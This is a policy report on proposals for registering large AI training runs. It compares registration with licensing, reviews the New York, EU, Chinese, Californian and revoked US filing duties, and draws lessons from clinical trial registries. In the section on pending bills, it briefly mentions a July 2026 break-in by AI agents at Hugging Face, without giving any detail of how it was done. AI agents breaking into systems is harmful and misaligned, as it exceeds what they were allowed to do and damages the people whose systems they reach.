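# Registering large AI training runs: what older registries show, what an entry would record, and how it could be checked

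## What registration is, and why it is proposed for AI training

Registration is a legal duty to give an authority set information about an activity. The authority must accept any complete filing, so registering means informing the state, not asking its permission. Many countries require registration for companies, food shops, aircraft and chemical plants. Since 2023, several lawyers and AI researchers have argued for a similar duty on developers of the largest AI models. They say it could serve as a regulatory floor, a minimum requirement for every covered party to which a legislature can add stricter rules.

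### Registration, notification, standards and licences

Anyone who opens a café in England, or sells cakes from a kitchen at home, must register with the local council at least 28 days before trading. According to the Food Standards Agency's *Getting ready to start your food business*, registration is free and the council cannot refuse it. Rugby Borough Council's *How to register your food business* explains that the owner need not wait for an inspection before opening. Blaby District Council's *Register a Food Business* warns that failing to register can lead to a fine, up to two years in prison, or both.

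Notification is a narrower duty than registration because it requires only one notice about one event. In Britain, *Client duties*, a part of the construction regulations, requires the client for a building project to notify the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the workplace safety regulator, before construction begins if the work will exceed 500 person days, or will last longer than 30 working days with more than 20 people working at once. A size threshold needs a counting rule, and HSE's *Construction (Design and Management) Regulations 2015*, a page of answers for the trade, says to count every day on which work is likely, including weekends and holidays. The notice is no longer needed once the project ends, whereas a register is a standing list whose entries somebody has to keep accurate, sometimes for decades. A registry of AI training would fall between the two, since training starts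 and stops like a building project but the resulting model may stay in use for years.

A mandatory standard sets rules for how people do something but doesn't require them to get permission first. For example, the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), does not approve ordinary cars before they go on sale. According to NHTSA's *New Manufacturers Handbook*, the manufacturer certifies that the vehicle meets the federal safety standards, must use "reasonable care" in doing so, and risks civil penalties for violations.

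Under licensing, an authority must formally approve an activity before it begins, as with a driving licence. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy states, calls this a "go or don't go" process. The authority can refuse or withdraw permission. Because a refusal can shut a person out of a trade, the OECD advises governments to license only activities that they cannot regulate effectively afterwards.

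A law's name does not always show whether it requires registration or licensing. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) describes registration as something like a "check-the-box activity" and licensing as a process of real review, but concedes that the line is often blurry. Its example is American pesticide "registration", which is in effect licensing, because the Environmental Protection Agency weighs a product's costs and benefits before deciding whether to approve it. One can tell which a law requires by checking whether officials may reject a complete form.

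### What a register gives a government

A register most obviously provides a list of who is doing what, but it can also provide someone to contact or sue. Before a foreign car maker offers a vehicle for import, it must name a permanent US resident to receive legal papers. NHTSA says this ensures that the agency can serve notice on the firm. Over time, officials can also use the entries as data for writing later rules. McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024), in *AI Model Registries*, expect this benefit even from a registry with no licences or mandatory standards attached.

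Guha and colleagues point out that registration would also give each AI system a fixed name. If three hospitals each report harm from an AI system, officials need those names to tell whether they face one faulty product or three. Guha and colleagues also cite evidence that hedge funds misreported less after they were required to register, so filing may change conduct as well as record it. But they think the benefit is clearest where the information informs a decision that a government has to make, and they want regulators to say first whether missing information is really what prevents good regulation.

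### What a training run is

A modern AI model is a neural network, which consists of a huge set of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure for combining them with an input to produce an output. To set the weights, a computer runs many examples through the network, measures the error in each output, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. A training run is one continuous computation, or a linked series of computations, that produces or substantially changes a model's weights. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in the run, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP).

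Take an invented case, the example run. Its developer uses 100,000 AI chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so assume that they reach 40 per cent of the peak on average. The run lasts 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. Then

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP.

One such chip alone would need more than 24,000 years. Developers therefore use a cluster, a set of chips linked closely enough to work on one training run. A developer can use fewer chips by training for longer, but only up to a point. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the growth of AI, expects for economic reasons that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile. The example run would still need about 33,000 chips if it lasted nine months.

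Hardware on that scale fills warehouses that draw as much power as small cities, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts the cost of the most expensive training run to date. By July 2026 the estimate was in the hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times the figure for GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. These rough estimates spread the price of the hardware over the run. The example run is not extravagant. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. It lists Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, as the largest known run at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, though newer models may well have passed it.

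The run that produces a named model is the last stage of the work. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, describe the earlier stages: experiments at various scales, synthetic data generation, and the training of models that the company never releases. A duty that covered only the final run would leave most research computing unregistered.

### Why compute stands in for capability

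Lawmakers who worry about powerful models would ideally measure what the models can do. They often measure training compute instead, and the evidence for doing so comes from what researchers call scaling laws, which Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, review. Researchers train models of one design with different amounts of compute and record the error that each makes when predicting the next word of a text. The error falls along a power law, which in its simplest form is

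L ≈ a × C^(−b),

where L is the error, C is the training compute, and a and b are positive constants fitted to the results. Every tenfold increase in C multiplies the error by the same factor, 10^(−b), so a developer can forecast roughly what a larger run will buy before paying for it. The forecast concerns average error. Skill at a particular task can jump unexpectedly, and particular tasks are what a regulator usually fears.

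The practical case for using compute may matter more than the statistical one. Chips are physical objects from a concentrated supply chain, so an inspector can count them, whereas data and algorithms can be copied freely. A developer can also calculate the FLOP of a planned run, as above, before there is a model to test.

Guha and colleagues regard compute as a loose proxy and expect it to get looser. Better algorithms give small models abilities that only the largest ones used to have, and further tuning, clever prompting or software tools can raise a model's abilities after release. Sastry and colleagues, who view the measure much more favorably, accept that narrow models trained with little compute may also be dangerous. So a compute threshold, the amount of training compute above which a legal duty applies, starts to become outdated as soon as a legislature sets it. This is less of a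 problem for registration than for licensing, because a harmless developer caught by a misplaced threshold only has to file a form and can still proceed. But the registry would have no entry for a dangerous model that falls below the threshold.

### The 2023 proposal for a national registry

The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, published an early and influential version of the idea in July 2023, four months after the release of GPT-4. In *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*, Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly (2023) argue that governments know about large models only what companies choose to disclose, and that each company can only guess at what its rivals have. They consider it democratically illegitimate for business executives, however careful, to be the only people who know about these models. The first step they propose is to find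 out who is training the most sophisticated ones.

Hadfield and colleagues proposed that each country set up a registry for models above a threshold of size and capability, set just above GPT-4. Developers would confidentially describe each model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities, but would not hand over the weights or the data files. Deploying an unregistered model or using its services would be illegal, so customers would have a reason to ask for proof of registration. Hadfield and colleagues wanted no other substantive duties for now, and contrasted their scheme with the European Union's draft AI Act, which included a public database and further requirements. If governments later saw a need for licences, registration would be an "important foundational step".

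They also expect that honest firms will register and that those evading the rule will merit closer scrutiny from law enforcement. This works only if officials learn about an unregistered model from some other source. The ban on using unregistered models helps with models on sale, since a customer may notice that the paperwork is missing. It helps much less with a model that a company trains and keeps for its own use, which is a reason to register training runs as well as products.

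The proposal makes de-registration the minimum penalty for inadequate or deceptive disclosure. Because nobody may use an unregistered model, removing an entry takes the model off the market, which gives the authority something close to the power to license models. The scheme remains a registration scheme only as long as officials may remove an entry because of faults in the filing, but not because of faults in the model itself.

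### What "floor" claims

One argument for starting with registration is its low cost. The developer of the example run already knows how many chips it uses, for how long and on what data, and recording this costs very little compared with the run itself. The authority's costs are harder to dismiss. Guha and colleagues, who now include Cuéllar, warn that registration is less simple than it looks. Officials may be able to check some statements only through in-depth audits, for which they may lack the powers or staff. A broad requirement would also bring in more filings than they could handle, since Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, alone held more than 120,000 models when the article appeared. Long forms could also burden small firms and the open-source researchers who produce much of the public knowledge about large models. A high compute threshold largely addresses the concerns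 about the number of filings and the burden on small firms, since few organisations can pay for a run near 10^26 FLOP, but it doesn't make statements easier to check.

The argument from timing seems stronger. American law requires NHTSA to state each car safety standard in objective terms, but Guha and colleagues report that AI researchers have no agreed way to quantify a property such as catastrophic risk. An authority that licensed training runs would have to refuse some of them, and it is far from clear what measure it would use. Registration needs no such measure. It is also a smaller political step in the United States, where, according to a Hoover Institution paper, a June 2026 executive order on voluntary model testing expressly disclaims any authority for mandatory licensing. Still, the OECD justifies licences on the grounds that later regulation cannot address some harms. If a model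 could cause such harm, waiting for standards to mature is also risky, and a registry by itself prevents nothing.

Advocates of registration as a minimum requirement also argue that it should come before stricter rules. Plausibly, a register would help officials design those rules, because they will struggle to decide whom to license, or what to demand, while they know only what companies publish. But licensing doesn't strictly require an earlier register. A licensing authority gets its list from the applications, and a state can license drivers without first registering them. In practice, registration and stricter duties often apply together. American car makers must send identifying details to NHTSA within 30 days of starting manufacture, and the safety standards bind them whether or not they do. In British food law, every business registers, and guidance from Rugby Borough Council places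 makers of certain meat, dairy, fish and egg products in a further category, "approved food premises".

### Three tests of a register

A register is complete if the people required to file have registered everything they should. The entries alone cannot show this, because the register looks the same whether an activity went unreported or never took place. An investigator needs an outside count to compare with the register. For training runs, the investigator might use records of chip sales or electricity use.

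An entry is accurate if it is true and stays true as owners, addresses and plans change. A register can cover every party and still hold thousands of out-of-date addresses, or it can hold accurate entries from only the half of an industry that filed.

The remaining test is whether governments then strengthened oversight, and whether the information in the register helped bring that about. A legislature may tighten the rules after a disaster without anyone having opened the register, in which case the change should not be credited to the register.

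## Which AI registration duties exist at the end of 2026

At the end of 2026, several laws require AI developers to file information with an authority. Depending on the law, the filing covers a company, a model, a product, or sometimes only a safety policy. The United States also briefly required advance reports on training runs.

### The American duty that lapsed

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023, came close to creating a registry of training runs. It directed the Commerce Department to collect reports from every company developing, or showing an intent to develop, a "dual-use foundation model", meaning a general-purpose model that could seriously threaten national security. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that lets presidents demand information from industry. Companies had to report current and planned training, who held the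 model's weights, how they were protected, and how the model did in red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Until the department wrote a more precise definition, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

The order also required anyone who acquired, built or held a large computing cluster to report its location and total computing power, whether or not they were training anything. The threshold was a peak of 10^20 operations per second, from machines in one data centre on a fast network. The example run's 100,000 chips, at 10^15 each, have exactly that peak. Of all the duties described here, this one came closest to providing an independent way to check for unreported runs. At 40 per cent utilisation, the example cluster would pass 10^26 FLOP in about 29 days, so an official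 who saw a cluster of that size in the reports, but no matching run, would have had good reason to ask the owner about it.

In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a regulation to make the reports routine. Each quarter, companies would declare any run or cluster above the thresholds that they had under way or planned for the next six months. The department would then send questions, which companies would have 30 days to answer. Only the government would see the answers. The developer of the example run would therefore have had to declare it before training began, unless it had planned the run at unusually short notice.

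The department had run a pilot survey but had not issued a final rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The quarterly system never started, so it provides no evidence about whether companies would have filed fully or honestly. The order lasted less than fifteen months, and its revocation shows that a president can end a duty based on a presidential order just by signing another.

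### New York registers companies

New York's duty comes from the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which the legislature passed in 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The registration duty is in section 1428 of the General Business Law, reproduced in full in the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026). A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model, even partly in the state, without a current disclosure statement on file with a new office within the Department of Financial Services. The full Act, also from the New York State Senate, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting the original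 run, later fine-tuning and other material changes. A developer is "large" if it and its affiliates took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

The statement must identify:

- the developer, with every name under which it does business
- its main place of business and each office it has in New York
- its owners (for a private company, everyone who holds 5 per cent or more now or did so in the past five years; for a publicly traded one, only holders of 50 per cent or more)
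- a main contact, who answers the government's inquiries, and two substitutes

None of these items concerns a model, a cluster or a run.

A developer must renew its statement every two years, or earlier if a frontier model changes owner or the reported information changes materially. Starting a training run does not trigger an early renewal, because it does not change the company's name, address, owners or contacts. If the developer of the example run filed in December 2026, it could train that model and several larger successors before its renewal fell due in December 2028, and section 1428 would not require it to mention any of them.

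A training run affects the duty under this section in one case, when it is a company's first run intended to exceed 10^26 operations. The Act counts anyone who has begun training a model and intends to use that much compute as a frontier developer. A company with enough revenue therefore comes under the duty on the day the run begins, rather than four weeks later when the compute used passes the threshold. The office still learns only that the company exists and where to write to it.

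A company could spend billions of its investors' dollars on training and not have to register, as long as its revenue stayed under $500 million. The Act also exempts accredited New York universities doing academic research, and any model that nobody develops, deploys or operates in the state. These two exceptions probably matter less than the revenue threshold, since few universities train frontier models and most companies that train them want customers in New York.

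This scheme is registration by the test in the previous section, because section 1428 gives the office no ground for refusing a complete statement from a developer that has paid its share of the costs. It does resemble a licence in that developers may not operate without a current filing. Registration is free for an English café, but here the department divides the cost of running the scheme among the large developers "in pro rata shares". The section does not say in proportion to what. The office must publish a list of the developers that have filed, without their contact details, and the section leaves open whether the list will also show their owners.

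New York could perhaps turn this into a register of training runs without passing another law. Section 1428 requires the statement to contain "all the information required by the office", and the Act also lets the office consider further reporting requirements if they would help safety and transparency. A developer might object that the legislature listed what the statement must contain and did not include training runs. The office's rulemaking power looks broad enough to overcome that objection, but the office would have to choose to use it.

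Every three months, or on another agreed schedule, a large developer must also send the office a confidential summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from using its own models internally. The office could learn of an unreleased model this way, but only after the company had trained it and started using it. When a developer releases a frontier model, long after the training run has ended, it must publish a transparency report with the release date, intended uses and similar details.

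The office is called DIGIT, short for Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust. It got its first full-time employee, a deputy director, in September 2026 (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). According to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, DIGIT opened its registration portal on 10 November, and large developers must register by 1 January 2027. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) lists OpenAI and Anthropic among these developers. The EconoTimes article, from 18 November, mentions no company that had already filed, but this means little because the deadline was still six weeks away. The first real test of whether the register is complete comes in January.

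### The European duty to notify

The European Union's AI Act requires providers to notify the European Commission of each general-purpose model with "high-impact capabilities". The Act presumes a model has these capabilities once its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the New York figure. The duty has applied since 2 August 2025, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*.

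Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 52*, a provider has two weeks to give notice from the moment the model meets the requirement or "it becomes known that it will be met". A company that sets aside 100,000 chips for 90 days knows well before training how much compute the run will use, so on a natural reading its two weeks start during planning. If it settles the plan more than two weeks ahead, the notice is due before training begins. A European Commission FAQ answer supports this reading, since it says that providers must notify when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models. A rule based on the crossing alone would let the company wait to give notice until about day 17, because the example run passes 10^25 FLOP on its third day.

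Article 52 does not settle how firm a plan must be before a developer "knows" that a run will cross the threshold. A cautious company would notify as soon as it approved the run. Because developers change budgets, lose access to chips and abandon designs, a less cautious one could argue that it knew nothing for certain until the count was close to the threshold. How to count the compute is a question for the Commission's guidelines, and it comes up again later in the design of a trigger.

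The AI Act's duties apply to providers that place models on the Union market, so a company that trains a very large model purely for its own use, with no plan to sell it in Europe, may have no duty to notify.

The notice must contain the information needed to show that the model meets the requirement. Article 52 does not require the location of the cluster or the dates of the run. A provider may add arguments that its model, despite its size, exceptionally poses no systemic risk, and the Commission may reject them. The Commission therefore decides how to classify the model, but not whether training may go ahead. If a provider does not file a notice, the Commission can classify the model itself, but it must first learn of the model some other way.

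Article 52(6) requires the Commission to ensure that a list of models with systemic risk is published, and to keep it up to date while protecting trade secrets. Some unofficial websites have reported such a list since May 2026, but the Commission's page on Article 52, which shows the law as it stood on 27 July 2026, links to guidelines on general-purpose models and not to a list. It is therefore safest to assume that the list has not yet been published, and people outside the Commission cannot use the notifications to see who is training which models. In September 2026 the Commission also declined to say which model versions were available in the Union, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), which cites the news site heise.

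The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. Three weeks later, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, its AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. More than 30 providers received one, and Cornelißen reports that they were mostly firms not yet in informal contact with the office. So the AI Office learns about the industry from direct questions and conversation as well as from notifications. The Commission can also restrict a model or order its withdrawal or recall, powers well beyond a registrar's. The notification duty supports those powers, much as food registration supports food inspection.

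The AI Act does have a register in the ordinary sense, a database of "high-risk" systems such as software that screens job applicants. It covers products with certain uses, regardless of how much compute went into them, so it would not list the example run. The Union has also postponed the high-risk duties to 2027 and 2028.

### China's algorithm filings

China has required filings for longer than either. Its rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, apply to online services that could sway public opinion or mobilise people. The provider must file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, within ten working days of starting the service. The filing includes the provider's name, the kind of service, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment and a public description. Under the rules as written, the regulator must accept any complete filing, issue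 a filing number within 30 working days and publish the entry.

China's measures of August 2023 require a security assessment, as well as the algorithm filing, for chatbots and other generative AI services that could sway public opinion. In practice, officials test a model's answers, largely for forbidden content, before the company may launch it. The Chinese word for the procedure translates as "filing", but the procedure works as a licence, much as American pesticide "registration" does.

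Neither set of rules contains a compute threshold, and both apply to services that people in China can use. The 2023 measures explicitly exclude organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public there. A developer could finish the example run, keep the model for its own engineers, and not have to file under either set of rules. Chinese filings give the state, and partly the public, a long list of AI products, but they don't identify which company is about to train the next large model.

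### California and Illinois

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It uses the same thresholds as New York, 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* describes the safety frameworks and transparency reports required by the two laws as identical. Large developers publish the framework on their websites and send summaries of their internal-use risk assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Developers report serious incidents to the same office. But SB 53 has no counterpart to section 1428, so developers don't have to register or notify the state before they begin a run.

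Ziosi and colleagues (2026) defend this design in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on how to carry out SB 53. They argue that companies hold most of the relevant expertise and should devise their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check the claims. The law would then produce the evidence that later rules need. This is close to the case for a register as a floor, with published documents in place of entries. But they also list which companies to cover among the early choices California has to make. A register would give officials a list of companies to start from, though it would not settle that question. Without one, officials can look at which companies have published a framework or sent in a summary, but those companies already accept that the law covers them.

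Illinois follows in 2027 with a law known as SB 315, according to Chip Dispatch. Ziosi and colleagues describe it as a framework inspired by SB 53, which makes it broadly a disclosure law. That description doesn't establish whether Illinois will keep a register, because New York also followed SB 53 and added one.

### Bills that would go further

In late October 2026, about two weeks before the New York portal opened, two state legislators introduced a successor to the RAISE Act. StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) describes its main terms. The bill would cover any frontier developer that had spent more than $1 billion on its models over three years, which would extend coverage to companies with no product on sale yet. Developers would have to report every quarter on how much of their AI research their own models carry out, and admit independent examiners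 licensed by the state. DIGIT could also limit the computing resources a developer uses for training or automated research where necessary to reduce catastrophic risks.

That last power would take New York a long way from registration towards licensing. Under section 1428, though, DIGIT would not learn of a training run from the present statement, and it could hardly limit a run it didn't know about. The bill's sponsors pointed to recent incidents, and Ben Snyder of the advocacy group Encode AI, who supports the bill, cited the July 2026 break-in by AI agents at Hugging Face. New York's register did not yet exist, so if the bill passes and the state gets stronger oversight soon after starting it, the register will not have been the reason.

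Congress has enacted no comparable duty. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) is still a bill. Another bill, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran announced in July 2026, would require developers to keep the technical ability to slow or shut down their systems, which this report classes as a mandatory standard rather than a registration duty. An executive order of December 2025 called for a "minimally burdensome" national policy and, as Spangler reports, set up a task force to challenge state AI laws that conflict with it. An executive order ended the federal reports but cannot repeal section 1428, though a successful lawsuit or an act of Congress that overrode state law could make the section unenforceable.

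### Which duties reach a run before it starts

Under current laws, only the European Commission has a good chance of hearing about the example run in advance, if the developer plans to offer the model in Europe and reads "becomes known" strictly. New York will have the company's address, and the table includes the revoked American order for comparison.

| Duty | What the filing concerns | When it falls due | Who sees it | Reaches a run before it starts? |
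|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (revoked January 2025) | Planned and current runs above 10^26 operations; large clusters | Proposed: quarterly, looking six months ahead | Federal government | Yes, while in force |
| New York, section 1428 (from January 2027) | The company | Before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model; then every two years or on a material change | DIGIT; the public gets a list of filers | No; a newcomer's first run brings the company in, but the statement does not describe the run |
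| EU AI Act, Article 52 | The model | Within two weeks of meeting the requirement, or of knowing that it will be met | Commission; public list required, but none on its Article 52 page | Yes, if the provider settles its plan early enough |
| China, algorithm filing | The algorithm behind a public service | Within ten working days of launch; official testing of chatbots comes before launch | Regulator; the public sees part | No |
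| California, SB 53 | No register; safety framework, released models, internal-use risk | Model report at release; risk summaries normally every three months | Public, or the Office of Emergency Services | No |

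## Clinical trials: what makes people file, and what they leave out

The AI duties now in force are too new to show whether developers will file on time or what they will report. Clinical trials have a much longer record, since the United States opened a public register of them in 2000. Anyone can download it, so researchers outside government have repeatedly counted who filed, who filed late and who left fields blank.

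### Why researchers register a trial before it starts

The people who run a trial see the result first and can decide whether to publish it. Suppose researchers run 20 trials of a drug that does nothing, and count a trial as a success if chance alone would produce a result that good only one time in 20. On average, one of the 20 will succeed by luck. If a journal publishes that one and the other 19 go unpublished, doctors who read the journal will conclude that the drug works.

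A single trial can also appear to succeed by chance if it measures enough outcomes. A heart trial might record deaths, heart attacks, blood pressure and days in hospital. If a useless drug is tested on ten unrelated measures, each with a 5 per cent chance of looking like a success, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40 per cent. Researchers are therefore supposed to name a primary outcome in advance, the measure by which they will judge the treatment. Outcome switching means replacing it after the results are known, without saying so.

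If trials are registered before their first patients join, readers can see that 20 began, even if only one published its results, and ask what happened to the other 19. They can also compare the published outcome with the promised one. Zarin, Ide and colleagues point out an ethical reason for registration in *Issues in the Registration of Clinical Trials*. Volunteers agree to take part on the understanding that the trial will inform medical knowledge, which it can't do if nobody sees the results.

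### The 1997 law and the journals' deadline

In 1997 Congress required sponsors (the companies, universities or agencies in charge of trials) to register some drug trials. The law covered only trials that tested whether a treatment worked against a serious or life-threatening condition and that were run under an investigational new drug application (IND). A sponsor files an IND with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American medicines regulator, before it gives an unapproved drug to people. The National Library of Medicine opened the register, ClinicalTrials.gov, in 2000 and let sponsors add any other trial voluntarily.

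Few sponsors registered their trials until the editors of leading medical journals intervened. From 13 September 2005, members of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors refused to consider a trial for publication unless its sponsor had registered it. In *Trial Registration at ClinicalTrials.gov between May and October 2005*, Zarin, Tse and Ide (2005) found that the register grew from 13,153 studies on 20 May to 22,714 on 11 October, a rise of 73 per cent, with a spike in the weeks around the deadline.

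The 1997 law can't explain the rise, because much of it came from sponsors the law did not bind. Company trials outside the IND system went from 77 to 1,348. Trials of treatments registered by universities, foundations and similar bodies went from 273 to 4,825, and about half of their new entries were for trials outside the United States. Japan's register also peaked that September, at 112 new trials, according to *Review of the registration of clinical trials in UMIN-CTR*, and then stayed below 40 a month until mid-2008. The drop suggests that many researchers were clearing a backlog, so the summer's growth probably overstates the lasting effect. But the journals' rule still seems the only likely reason for registrations to rise in both countries in the same month. Zarin and colleagues could not say what share of all trials was on the US register, because nobody knew how many trials existed.

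Editors could enforce the rule by asking for a registration number, without inspectors or courts. It also worked on sponsors who might later want to hide a bad result, because a sponsor has to register before it knows how the trial will turn out. If it doesn't register, it loses the chance to publish a good result.

A developer starting a training run is in a similar position, because it does not yet know how good the model will be. Under the ban on unregistered models that Hadfield and colleagues proposed, it would have to register to keep the option of selling the model. The ban would give a company that keeps its model in-house less reason to register, just as the journals' requirement gave none to a sponsor with no interest in publishing.

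### What sponsors wrote in the boxes

Zarin and colleagues also looked at what the entries contained. The law required sponsors to name the treatment but did not specify how informative the name had to be. Register staff could reject a blank box, but they had little power over one that contained only "investigational drug". Four of the largest drug companies made entries of this kind.

| Company | Entries with no real drug name, 20 May 2005 | Same, 11 October 2005 |
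|---|---|---|
| Merck | 120 of 132 | 1 of 184 |
| GlaxoSmithKline | 53 of 104 | 48 of 232 |
| Pfizer | 22 of 75 | 32 of 299 |
| Lilly | 3 of 96 | 3 of 232 |

The 571 other companies on the register always gave a name or serial number. Merck corrected nearly all its old entries within a few months, so it evidently could have supplied the names earlier. More entries may have been vague than the table shows, because the search caught only obvious phrases and would have missed an entry that said "antibiotic".

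Companies could leave the primary outcome field blank, and they did so for 24 per cent of the 2,670 treatment trials they registered over the summer. Pfizer filled it in for 221 of 224 trials and Novartis for 8 of 239. Zarin and colleagues read 657 completed fields from the ten largest companies and found that 31 per cent gave both a specific measure and a time, such as deaths from any cause at 30 days. Another 17 per cent gave something like "tolerability", which would let a researcher claim success on almost any result. Some companies objected that naming drugs and outcomes early would reveal commercial secrets, and AI developers could make the same argument about their training plans.

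The companies that wrote "investigational drug" had registered their trials, so a count of entries would have shown them as compliant. An AI developer could likewise give a run's purpose as "research" unless the rules specify what an acceptable answer must contain.

### The duty to report results

The 1997 law did not require sponsors to publish their results. The Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act added that requirement in 2007 for many trials of drugs and medical devices. Sponsors must post a summary of results on ClinicalTrials.gov within a year of the primary completion date, when the last participant has the final check-up for the primary outcome. *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results* notes that the Act does not cover most of the more than 500,000 studies on the register, including observational studies and the earliest (phase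 1) drug trials.

For almost ten years, until a detailed rule took effect in January 2017, people disagreed about which trials the Act covered. This made compliance hard to measure. The best-known early study, *Compliance with results reporting at ClinicalTrials.gov* (Anderson, Chiswell and colleagues, 2015), used an algorithm to pick out 13,327 trials that the Act very likely covered and that had ended between January 2008 and August 2012. Sponsors had reported results within a year for 13.4 per cent of them, and for 38.3 per cent by September 2013.

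Those figures understate sponsors' compliance. Anderson and colleagues reviewed a sample and found that 45 per cent of the industry-funded trials did not have to report after all, compared with 6 to 9 per cent of the others. Industry funded about two-thirds of the trials, so roughly a third of the whole group may have been exempt. On the most generous assumption, that every on-time report came from a trial the Act covered, the on-time rate among covered trials would be about 20 per cent, which is still very low.

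In *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*, DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) applied the 2017 rule's criteria to all 316,342 trials on the register, leaving out any whose status was in doubt. By 16 September 2019, results were due for 4,209 trials. Sponsors had reported results on time for 1,722 of these (40.9 per cent), and on time or late for 2,686 (63.8 per cent). The on-time share had not risen since July 2018.

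An on-time rate of 41 per cent, compared with at most 20 per cent before, looks like a real improvement, and the clearer rule may explain part of it. In *FDA Focuses on Closing the Clinical Trial Reporting Gap for Research Integrity*, Tidmarsh describes a January 2025 study that also found better reporting after 2017, particularly in trials funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research. Tidmarsh co-wrote that study before becoming head of the FDA's drug centre.

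A sponsor's size and experience seem to matter a great deal. In the analysis by DeVito and colleagues, the odds of reporting on time were about 12 times higher for the sponsors with the most registered trials than for those with the fewest. The odds for companies were about three times those for universities and other non-government bodies. The US government's trials did worst, with 31.4 per cent reported on time. Many universities had nobody in charge of reporting. *Evaluating the current landscape of clinical trials registration and results reporting policies* revisits a survey published in 2018, which found that only 35 per cent of academic organisations had a policy on reporting results.

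This is mildly encouraging for an AI register, since the companies that train the largest models have legal departments and would file repeatedly. But DeVito and colleagues also found that overdue trials were more likely to stay unreported if they had a company sponsor. This may be because some companies file routinely and others have decided not to.

In spring 2026 the FDA announced that the register had no results for 29.6 per cent of the trials that were past their deadline and very likely to fall under the Act. About 70 per cent had therefore reported, compared with 64 per cent in 2019, though the FDA used its own method and gave no on-time figure. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) examined 6,763 studies linked to new drugs approved between 2016 and 2024 and found that the average time to post results exceeded the one-year limit even for these drugs.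 Europe does about as well, with 48 per cent of results posted within the legal time (Pkhakadze, 2026, *Key Finding*).

*Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* found summary results on the register for 46 per cent of 1,091 trials that ended between 2014 and 2017, and contrasts this with 77 per cent for trials under a legal or NIH mandate. It concludes that a mandate seems to help even if nobody enforces the fines. The gap points that way, but the second group includes many companies, which report more reliably anyway.

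### A fine that nobody has paid

In 2019 the FDA could fine a sponsor up to $12,103 for each day that trial results were late, or about $4.4 million for a year. DeVito and colleagues estimated that strict enforcement would have brought in over $4 billion by September 2019, but they found no record of any fines.

Before the FDA can fine a sponsor, it sends a "Pre-Notice" inviting the sponsor to fix the problem, then reviews the case again. If the problem remains, the agency may issue a formal Notice of Noncompliance, which gives the sponsor another 30 days. By April 2026, according to FDA Law Blog's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t*, the agency had sent 232 Pre-Notices since 2013 and eight formal notices since 2021. DeVito and colleagues had counted 2,487 trials in breach in the first 20 months under the new rule alone. If every Pre-Notice had gone to one of those trials, fewer than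 one in ten would have received one.

That April, Columbia Gorge News reported that none of the warnings had led to a fine. In July, the penalty column in the table on the FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* page of notices was still empty. Russo (2026) reports in *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* that the FDA sent two more noncompliance letters in October, to the drug companies Duchesnay and Addex.

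The FDA chose this approach deliberately. It told DeVito and colleagues in 2018 that it wanted voluntary compliance and would concentrate on riskier trials and repeat offenders. Universities Allied for Essential Medicines (UAEM), a campaign group, later petitioned it for more notices, fines where appropriate and a public list of Pre-Notices. In 2024 the FDA granted the petition in part, publishing the list but refusing to commit to fines, as Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting* explains. On 30 March 2026, it sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials. Some recipients may already have submitted results that were still going through quality checks.

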